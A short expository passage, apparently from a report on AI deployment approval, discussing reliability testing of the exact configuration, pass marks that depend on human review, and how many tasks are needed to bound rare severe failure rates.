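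Approving a deployment requires tests of the actual application. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration that people will use. They count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a person for help. In principle, an ARIA-style test with users is the best basis for approval, supplemented by the agent measures if the application can act on its own. The organisation has to set its own pass marks, since NIST did not design ARIA for certification.

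Those pass marks should depend on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts without review. Measuring rare, severe failures also takes far more tests than a typical benchmark contains. If an application completes 26 independent tasks without a severe failure, its true severe failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a severe failure. The results would apply only to the configuration tested, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes.
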